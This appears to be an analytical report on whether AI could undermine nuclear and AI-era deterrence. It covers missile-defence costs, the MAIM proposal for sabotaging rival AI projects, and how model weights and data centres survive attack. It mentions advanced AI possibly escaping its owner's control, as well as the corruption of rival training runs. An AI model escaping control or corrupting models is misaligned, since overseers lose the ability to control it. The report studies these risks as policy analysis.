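The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically in response to signs that the national leadership was gone. According to Pimpale, it instead passed launch authority to officers in a bunker if nobody could contact the leadership, and the officers decided whether to launch. Pimpale's account is more convincing because he cites an interview with a retired Soviet general, who said that planners had briefly considered a fully automatic system but rejected it because of the danger of accidental war. Russia reportedly still operates Perimeter.

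American presidents have also delegated some launch authority to military officers in advance, though the details are secret. A decapitation strike lowers w in the condition for deterrence given earlier, p × w × D > G, where w is the chance that the victim retaliates with the weapons it has left. Delegation raises w, but it also raises the chance of a launch when there has been no attack, because more people can give the order.

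*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a more extreme system, which fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch with a coded signal at regular intervals. If the signal were due every day and had a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over ten years would be about 0.4%. If it failed once in 100,000 times, the chance would be about 3.6%. Goldstein and Salib regard such systems as extraordinarily dangerous, but think a government might build one if it feared AI-enabled domination enough.

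AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that it is unlikely that any government will let machines decide on a launch, because an enemy could deceive them and there is very little data on nuclear war to train them with. A government that feared a decapitation strike would therefore be more likely to give launch authority to additional officers than to an AI.

### The price of stopping a missile

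Pimpale's argument depends most on missile defence, since the rest of his plan is likely to miss some weapons. A defence can attack a missile at three stages of its flight. In the first few minutes, the missile's burning engines make it easy to track, and it hasn't yet released its warheads. For the next 20 minutes or so, the warheads coast through space, often among decoys. In the last half-minute, the atmosphere slows the lighter decoys and exposes the warheads, but by then each interceptor can protect only a small area.

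The United States has 44 interceptors designed to hit warheads in space, and each has about a 55% chance of success. If they faced the roughly 90 warheads on one American submarine, about 66 warheads would get through, 46 because no interceptor was aimed at them and about 20 because their interceptors failed.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it, to explain why nobody has built more interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. But if AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the attacker would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

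These illustrative figures assume a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's cost, but elsewhere in the article Pimpale forecasts a reduction of about tenfold. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as a missile, and the defence would still spend more than the attacker if it needed more than one interceptor per missile.

The ratio matters less if a first strike has already destroyed most of the victim's weapons. The table shows the cost of firing seven interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting, at every object. It uses two prices per interceptor, the $70 million that an American one cost in 2011 and the $3 million that Pimpale thinks AI could make possible.

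| Surviving force | Objects to hit | Interceptors | Cost at $70 million each | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 warheads, no decoys | 30 | 210 | $15 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 30 warheads, 10 decoys each | 330 | 2,310 | $162 billion | $7 billion |
| 90 warheads, 10 decoys each | 990 | 6,930 | $485 billion | $21 billion |

A rich state could pay for the first row today. The lower price would make a very large difference in the other two. The costs exclude radars and launch sites, and an American interceptor silo costs about $21 million. Even with seven interceptors fired at each object, at least one warhead would have an 11% chance of getting through in an attack with 30 warheads, and a 29% chance in an attack with 90. These percentages assume that interceptors fail independently. If they all ran the same software and it misclassified a new decoy as a warhead, firing seven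 at each object would waste most of them.

AI could help tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale suggests using lasers to heat each object's surface, which would push a light decoy slightly off course and leave a heavy warhead almost unaffected. But an AI program needs examples to learn from, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals can hide their decoys or alter their missile tests to make those examples misleading. New decoys are also usually much cheaper than new interceptors.

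### A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released warheads or decoys. An American plan of 1987, Brilliant Pebbles, called for 10,000 of them. The interceptors would circle the Earth constantly in low orbit, so at any moment nearly all would be too far from a launch to reach the missile in time.

Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and that stopping ten fired in quick succession from the same place takes 100,000. Each interceptor would weigh about a tonne. He expects AI and mass production to cut the price of each interceptor to $100,000, and reusable rockets to cut the cost of reaching orbit to $100 a kilogram. Building 100,000 interceptors would then cost $10 billion and launching them another $10 billion, for a total of $20 billion.

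Reaching orbit now costs about $1,600 a kilogram. He estimates from old government figures that a Brilliant Pebbles interceptor would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money. At those prices, the total would be $250 billion to $310 billion. That is over twelve times his estimate, but the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence and could afford it over a decade. It would also have to replace the interceptors as they wore out or fell out of orbit.

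Adding missiles would be a much cheaper response. On Pimpale's own figures, each additional missile that a submarine could fire at the same moment would require another 10,000 interceptors, costing $2 billion. At $1 million a missile, the cost-exchange ratio would be 2,000 to 1 against the defence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, gives a lower figure of 1,600 interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, but the ratio would still be 320 to 1. The defence does better if the missiles are far apart, because different satellites would be in range of each. But a single American submarine carries 20 missiles, and Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about ten of them. Cheaper ground-based interceptors would have to stop the rest.

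The United States is already trying to build a smaller version, called Golden Dome, which combines ground-based defences with interceptors in space. President Trump announced it in May 2025 and said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. It was still in development in 2026, and the government had not published how many space interceptors it planned. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that space interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of about $3.5 trillion over the same period for a system that might stop North Korea's whole arsenal but could not stop Russia's.

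### Two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could achieve a disarming capability in two to five years. Missile defence alone would take three to five years, so it largely determines the overall timeline.

He bases his expected savings partly on the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI eliminated both, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, a two- or threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by 70% to 80%. Some of that cut is plausible because engineering labour also accounts for much of the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

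Manufacturing and launch may be harder to speed up than design. A hundred thousand interceptors would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes would need 1,000 flights to launch them, or nearly one a day for three years. Pimpale himself considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty, because much of it depends on the unwritten skills and experience of people who work in factories.

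The plan's surprise attack also depends on secrecy, but its missile defence would be impossible to hide. A surprise attack works best against a victim on peacetime alert, but a rival that saw thousands of interceptors going into orbit would have years to send out its submarines and disperse its launchers. Pimpale recognises that missile defence fits better with an open build-up, in which the leading state hopes its rival will give in without a war. But the rival would then know which defences it had to defeat.

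China's recent buildup gives an idea of how much a rival could expand its arsenal in that time. The Pentagon estimates that China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. A rival could also attack the satellites or use weapons that missile defence cannot stop, such as nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled into ports. Pimpale replies that the leading state's AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next one. This could well be true of software, but it is less convincing when the rival is building more of a missile it already knows how to make and the leader must launch thousands of satellites in response.

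### How much a large lead would change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold, because an attacker needs near certainty that it can defeat weapons and networks it cannot test itself against. A defender only has to make the attacker's success uncertain, often with cheap measures that require no advanced AI. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and doubted that the president would risk the country on that claim. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

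Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence in their conclusion depends on how quickly AI progress produces a military advantage compared with how quickly other states adapt, and they accept that a very rapid advance in AI could change that conclusion. If other states adapt too slowly, there may be periods when one side is vulnerable. These periods are especially dangerous if the advantage comes from better analysis of existing intelligence, because the vulnerable side might not know about it.

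An attacker might also settle for destroying most of an enemy's arsenal. Winter-Levy described a long-running dispute between strategists who think destroying 90% of it is pointless, because the rest would still be devastating, and those who see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. American policy has long favoured limiting the damage. If AI made that seem achievable, a president might be more willing to escalate a war even without expecting to disarm the enemy completely.

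Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the technology. They point out that nuclear weapons are based on simple designs from the 1940s and are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable. They think the survival of nuclear deterrence matters more than who first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In their view, whoever builds AGI first will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but they expect great danger whoever wins if it fails.

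Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI far more capable than people could give one state superweapons and a dominance its rivals could not resist. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the paper, Zvi likewise regards the approach of such AI as a threat to the power of everyone not developing it. Nobody can rule out a weapon not yet imagined, but the attacker would still have to build it and trust it to work the first time against every part of an enemy's nuclear force.

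### Gains too small to provoke a nuclear war

A state with a large AI lead may not need to disarm its rival. According to Goldstein and Salib, nuclear weapons protect a country's territory much better than its influence abroad. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. Similarly, a state far ahead in AI could win wars in third countries while its rival's arsenal remained intact.

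*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear arsenals mainly give states time, which helps only those that can use it to develop their own AI and strengthen their forces. The leading state could take what it wanted in steps too small to justify a nuclear response. For example, it might build overwhelming conventional forces near Taiwan while carrying out deniable attacks on Chinese industry and using propaganda to convince China's elite that a war was unwinnable.

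Suppose a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm to a country and each concession would do 20. Starting a war over any one concession would be irrational, but 50 concessions would do as much harm as the war. The attacker does not know how many concessions the country will accept before going to war. If each one carried a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear war, 50 would carry a 64% chance. The essay acknowledges that a leader may endure a great deal and then react violently to something minor.

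AI might reduce the risk by predicting or manipulating the rival's leaders. The essay predicts that highly persuasive AI will work well on people who face it alone, but less well on leaders who have their own AI advisers. It therefore argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. Russia has a large arsenal but little AI, and the essay predicts that the country will decline until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

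The Soviet example shows that a nuclear state can collapse without a military defeat, but Russia kept the arsenal and still deters attack with it. North Korea is evidence against the prediction about smaller powers. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but Winter-Levy pointed out that they still have little ability to force it to do anything it strongly opposes. An AI lead would have to produce a different kind of pressure, and the essay's best candidates, persuasion and attacks the leading state can deny carrying out, are still largely speculative.

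### Fear of a coming vulnerability

A state that feared losing its deterrent could react dangerously even if the technology never worked. In Schelling's model, the more a state would gain from a successful surprise attack, the less it has to suspect the other side before attacking first seems sensible. Leaders who believed, even wrongly, that AI had made a surprise attack more valuable would therefore attack on weaker suspicion.

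Pimpale expects governments that feared this to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and threaten each other's satellites. They might also turn against the AI projects and chip factories behind the danger. Winter-Levy worries that measures that protect a force can also cause accidents. Mobile launchers that drive faster crash more often, and officers with launch authority can misunderstand what is happening.

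The dangers can reinforce one another. If the United States moved its submarines closer to China to shorten their missiles' flight time, China might prepare to launch on less evidence of an attack, and an American president would then have more reason to fear a mistaken Chinese launch. A state that expected to lose its deterrent within a few years might also decide that a confrontation now was safer than one later.

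### Limits that rivals could verify

*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) suggests that if new sensors and data analysis made nuclear states' forces vulnerable, those states could strengthen deterrence, put more effort into defences or negotiate to keep one another's second strikes viable. A treaty could, for instance, limit surveillance satellites, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research.

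Such limits would be useful even if a government might later break them. If a treaty allowed 1,000 space interceptors, expanding to 100,000 would take years of launches that other states could see. Those states would have time to respond before they lost their deterrent, and less reason to panic beforehand.

The leading state would have to want such a treaty. Pimpale thinks it would demand large concessions, because its bargaining position would improve every year it waited. But waiting would be dangerous, since its defences would be incomplete and a frightened rival might fire on a false alarm. He suggests the leader could make its promises believable by depositing older weapon designs or AI model weights that would go to its rival if it cheated.

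Limits on AI would be much harder to verify than limits on satellites, because military research can run on the same chips as commercial work. Pimpale proposes AI inspectors that could examine secret facilities, report whether they had found a violation, and then have their memories erased. Both sides would need to trust the inspector, but the state best able to build it would also be best able to tamper with it.

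Counting satellites from the ground has a weakness too. Pimpale suggests that a state could secretly add radar to communications satellites, or hide nuclear warheads in a supposed space data centre. Inspectors could catch this by examining satellites before launch, but each government would then have to reveal secret equipment to its rival.

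## What would count as retaliation between AI powers

A nuclear-armed state may keep its second strike even if a rival gets well ahead of it in AI. States and companies without nuclear weapons need some other way to make an attack on their data centres too costly. An AI equivalent of a second strike would have to pass six tests:

- Something survives the attack that the victim can use to retaliate, as submarines at sea survive a strike on silos.
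- It can reach the attacker. A missile needs enough range, and a cyberattack needs a way into the attacker's networks.
- It does damage that the attacker will not accept.
- The victim can identify the attacker. Radar shows where a missile came from, but the source of a cyberattack may stay unclear for months.
- The attacker believes that the victim would carry out the threat, even at the risk of a further attack.
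- The attacker knows about the threat beforehand. A secret weapon can serve for revenge, but it deters nobody.

These tests fit the condition for deterrence given earlier, p × w × D > G. Survival and reach together make up p, and D is the damage. The chance of retaliation, w, falls if the victim is unsure whom to punish or afraid to punish them.

Software makes the last test unusually hard to pass. A navy can announce that it has submarines at sea without revealing where they are, but a state that demonstrated its access to a rival's power grid would help the rival close it off. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that secrecy makes it especially difficult to signal AI capabilities by demonstrating them. She also recalls Schelling's requirement that a threat contain some reassurance, since a government that expects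 an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

### Surviving, rebuilding and hitting back

Suppose state A destroys all of state B's large data centres. If B still has a copy of its model weights in a vault, part of its AI capability has survived. If B is running the model in new data centres two years later, it has rebuilt. But B has retaliated only if it has harmed A, and neither the vault nor the new data centres do that by themselves.

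Rebuilding can still discourage an attack, because it reduces what the attacker gains. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. Suppose A gains 10 units for every year that B has no advanced AI, but loses 15 units in weapons, trade and damaged alliances by attacking. If B needs three years to rebuild, A gains 30, which is more than it loses. If B needs only one year, A gains 10 and ends up worse off, even if B never retaliates. But if A could use that year to build a permanent lead, rebuilding quickly would not protect B, and B would need a way to punish A.

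A state could also retaliate even if none of its AI survived, using ordinary missiles, for example, or malware it had planted in the attacker's networks years earlier. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Both measures would lower an attacker's expected gain, but neither is retaliation.

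### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence between AI powers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which both sides have a second strike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could let one state dominate its rivals, or endanger everyone if that state lost control of it. Because rivals would be in danger either way, they would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If every government expects this sabotage, none is likely to try to race ahead.

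The trigger for sabotage is a project that could upset the balance of power. The clearest example is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AIs do all the research needed to build the next generation. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly. Ordinary commercial use of AI is not meant to trigger sabotage.

The saboteur would start with mild measures and move up a ladder if they failed:

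1. Spies and hackers find out how far the rival's project has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training runs, for example by corrupting the model.
3. The saboteur openly attacks the data centres, or their power and cooling, with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks them physically.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. It also shows the saboteur whether a milder measure was enough.

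Several other measures are meant to prevent uncontrolled escalation. Governments would tell each other in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and open them to inspection, partly by AI systems. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also advises states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it, and states could deliberately improve both abilities.

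A state that follows MAIM attacks because its rival is making progress, whereas a second strike answers an attack, so MAIM is not a second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, describing MAIM as pre-emption and comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The attacking state does not need forces that can survive an attack, because nobody has attacked it. It needs to find its rival's project in time, be able to stop it, and accept the consequences.

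In some cases MAIM is, strictly speaking, compellence rather than deterrence. Lonergan explains that deterrence aims to preserve the status quo, while compellence aims to change something an adversary has already begun. Several companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so a government that threatened to wreck their projects unless they stopped would be compelling them. Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence because the other side has to give way visibly.

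The threat in MAIM may also stop being mutual if a state that is racing ahead can use sabotage too. Suppose A disables B's data centres, and B's hackers depended on the AI that ran in them. A can continue its own project, but B has lost the means to sabotage it. To keep the threat mutual, each side would need a second-strike capability, meaning a means of sabotage that would survive the other's attack.

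### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. It concludes that AI sabotage lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain. The table shows their comparison alongside the reply from MAIM's defenders.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
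|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, so no single step clearly justifies an attack | An intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and vague threats can also deter |
| The victim can see an attack coming | A state could hide its project, and outsiders may misjudge what the AI can do | Poor visibility is a danger in any race, and inspections would reduce it |
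| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's code and communications | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can tell who would do it |
| Retaliatory forces very probably survive | Nobody knows what would survive an attack by advanced AI | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation very probably succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move their work | Large data centres are hard to hide, company security is lax and chip supply chains are fragile |
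| Weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape its owner's control | This danger gives even allies a reason to object to a recursion |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | Norms change, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The reply deals fairly well with attribution. A company may hesitate to spend billions on a project it expects someone to sabotage, even if it will never learn who did it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line, and it can't do that if the rival's engineers mistake it for a bug in their own code.

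If MAIM does not depend on retaliation, the long peace between nuclear powers is not evidence that it would work. Attempts to stop other countries' weapons programmes would be a better comparison, and several of those led to air strikes.

Detecting a rival's progress is the harder problem. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American weather aircraft collected radioactive debris on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, some senior officials still doubted that the American monopoly had ended. The institute expects no comparable evidence of the first superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

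*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this reasoning is circular. MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also objects that an intelligence recursion is about the last moment anyone could react. It suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These would be easier to monitor, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to disrupt it.

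Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence at all. A government would have to describe a capability that nobody has seen and identify reliable signs that a rival was close to it. If everyone believed the capability would bring an enormous advantage, there might be no threat strong enough to stop them from developing it. She thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of AI in particular situations. She says they have had more success deterring specific cyberattacks than malicious hacking in general.

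### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

RAND researchers object that if the punishment for racing is losing the project, and giving in also means losing it, a state may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

To see how effective sabotage would have to be, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage would only end the project, the state should go ahead unless the chance of sabotage succeeding is above 90%. At 50%, the project is still worth 40 units on average after costs. To deter the state, the saboteur would have to inflict more than 80 units of other damage each time it stopped the project. Deterrence would then require punishment as well as denial, and therefore the higher steps of the ladder.

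MIRI doubts that sabotage can come close to 90%. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. Developers who discover tampering with a training run can go back to an earlier version of the model. In war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. MIRI notes that the sample is small, and war games cannot show how well real sabotage would work. Still, the games suggest that states may practise sabotage continuously instead of holding it in reserve as a threat.

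RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with game theory. It treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, even though both would do better if they cooperated than if neither did. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, both sides choose sabotage.

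Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not have to stop every project to be useful. A state that had to protect itself against sabotage would have less to spend on research, and other states would see its refusal to negotiate as a warning of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is much weaker than the claim in the name, that malfunction is assured.

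Fear of retaliation may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose China puts the harm of American domination at 500 units and that of a nuclear war at 1,000. It sees a 50% chance of domination if it does nothing, and sabotage has a 60% chance of preventing that domination. Sabotage is the better choice only if the risk of causing a nuclear war is below about 17%. If China thought the chance of domination was 10%, the limit would be about 3%. So China would have to be quite sure of the danger before it attacked, and it would have to make that judgement from outside the American project.

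*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. A state that objected to a rival's project would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later estimated the probability that the whole argument holds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of them hold. These are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, while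 lowering each by ten would give 15%.

### Vulnerable data centres and protected forces

Nuclear stability combined vulnerable cities with protected weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left most of their people exposed, while both kept spending on submarines and hardened silos. They could protect their weapons without protecting their cities because the two were separate targets in different places.

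The AI data centre that trains the model a rival fears could also run the AI that would plan and carry out retaliation. MAIM works only if rivals can disable that data centre, in which case a second strike that relied on it would not work.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to carry out a disarming first strike, whereas MAIM makes threatening a first strike a policy. Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also hide, disperse and harden their AI systems, and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

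Mazarr's plan addresses the fear of attack but gives up the means of stopping a rival's bid for dominance. He accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could overpower the rest. If he is wrong, rivals would face a hardened project they could no longer interrupt. He also does not specify which weapons a state would use to retaliate.

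The two approaches call for opposite policies on data centres. According to Delaney, someone who prefers MAIM should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside and interfere without using missiles. Someone who prefers that the United States race ahead should harden the data centres, learn to train models across many sites and threaten severe retaliation for any sabotage. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated, even when technology allowed them to spread it out, to stay vulnerable to each other.

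Lonergan reports an argument by Edward Geist that AI may be more useful for deceiving an enemy than for finding its forces. It could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes a disarming strike less reliable and so helps nuclear deterrence hold. If the same is true of AI projects, a saboteur could never be sure of having found them all, which would support a second-strike capability but weaken MAIM.

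### Separating the prize from the weapon

The conflict is less severe if retaliation needs far less computing power than a bid for dominance. Suppose a state has a million advanced chips and would need 500,000 to race for superintelligence, but only 20,000 to run the AI for a damaging counterattack. It could protect 20,000 chips and leave the rest exposed. Rivals could then stop the race by destroying just over half of the chips, and the state could still retaliate. If retaliation needed 600,000 chips, any attack that stopped the race would also prevent retaliation.

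Such a separation has some basis, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. But a rival would have to believe that the protected chips were only for retaliation, and a hidden reserve would look much like chips hidden for a bid for dominance. The state would also have to keep shrinking its reserve and let its rivals check. If researchers halved the number of chips needed for a bid for dominance every year, the number would fall from 500,000 to about 15,600 after five years, and the reserve of 20,000 would be large enough for one. Unless the state also updated the model in the reserve, its rivals' defences might improve until the counterattack no longer worked.

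Retaliation could instead come from weapons that do not depend on data centres, such as nuclear or conventional missiles, so losing the data centres would not prevent it. But this would not help a state without such weapons, and a nuclear power would be relying on the second-strike capability it already has.

Even perfect separation would leave a conflict over the protected force's purpose. If that force can punish any attack on the exposed data centres, rivals will be afraid to sabotage them, and the state can race for superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative for the United States, which could commit in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements about red lines.

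For MAIM and a second strike to coexist, each state would have to tolerate attacks on its most dangerous AI projects and retaliate only for attacks on everything else. A saboteur would need to trust its rival to show this restraint before it acted. The victim would need to tell within hours which kind of attack it was under, even though the same data centre might be training a new model, serving banks and working for the armed forces.

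## Whether an AI capability can survive an attack on its data centres

To keep using its AI after an enemy bombs its data centres, a state needs the model weights, chips to run them on, electricity, network links, and people who can operate the system. The weights are by far the easiest of these to protect, and large concentrations of chips are the hardest.

### Copies of the weights

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. If each one takes up 8 bits, a model with a trillion parameters fills about one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a pack of cards. An owner who has spent billions of dollars on training can make dozens of copies for almost nothing and put them in bank vaults, embassies and military bases.

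If there are 50 copies and an attack has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance of losing all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With 100 copies, it falls to 0.003%.

A common-mode failure, in which one fault affects every copy, would remove the protection that backups provide. Someone might have tampered with the original before the owner copied it, or every storage site might have the same software flaw. The owner might also lose the one key that unlocks every encrypted copy. The owner can reduce these risks by keeping older versions offline and regularly loading copies onto separate machines to check that they still work.

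Keeping more copies also increases the risk of theft. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each copy in a given year, they have a 39% chance of stealing at least one of 50 copies. The owner would still have the model, but a rival could study the stolen weights and prepare its defences.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did in 2024 with its largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters). An attacker could not find every copy of such a file. But the attacker can download it too, so publishing the weights protects the model without giving its original owner any advantage.

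### What a copy needs in order to run

Analysts often measure computing power in H100s, which are Nvidia chips. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the owner needs two servers, or 16 chips, which leaves some memory for the data the model generates as it runs.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, rates the H100 chip at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 16 chips could in theory produce about 16,000 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so a tenth of that, or 1,600, is a safer assumption. If each instance of the model (one stream of work on one task) produces 30 tokens a second,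 the two servers can run about 50 instances.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts alone and about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, with the rest of their servers and network equipment. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimated cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI data centre, including the chips. The table combines these figures.

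| Instances at work | H100 chips | Power, before cooling | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 24 kilowatts | $1.2 million |
| 50,000 | 16,000 | 24 megawatts | $1.2 billion |
| 1 million | 320,000 | 480 megawatts | $24 billion |

These figures are rough, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations, while long tasks need more memory. But even if the figures were wrong by a factor of three, someone could run 50 instances in a basement, while a million would need one of the world's larger data centres.

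Electricity can be as hard to replace as chips. The 50,000 instances would need about 30 megawatts, including cooling. If an attack cut off the public grid, the owner could switch to diesel generators. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, these would burn 180,000 litres a day. Delivering that much fuel would take about six tanker lorries a day, which an enemy could notice and follow.

### Where the chips are

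Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it runs for the AI company Anthropic, as the largest in November 2026. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene could draw 824, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. About 80% of the time, these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

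Nobody could hide data centres of this size. Epoch finds them using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside.

Most of the world's AI computing power is outside the largest data centres, though. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that at the end of March 2026 all the sites Epoch tracked had computing power equal to 5.2 million H100s, out of 20.2 million worldwide. The five largest had about 2.1 million combined, so destroying all five would have left about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power intact. Much of the rest is in older or smaller data centres, and Epoch says those below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

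A single owner can be much more exposed. In Epoch AI's data for late May 2026, one site, Prometheus, had 82% of the Meta capacity that Epoch tracked. The only Chinese site in the data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in January. China probably has more capacity than outsiders can find, which would give it some protection.

### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another strike landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran chose the Emirati sites deliberately. They were ordinary cloud data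 centres, much smaller than those that train the largest AI models.

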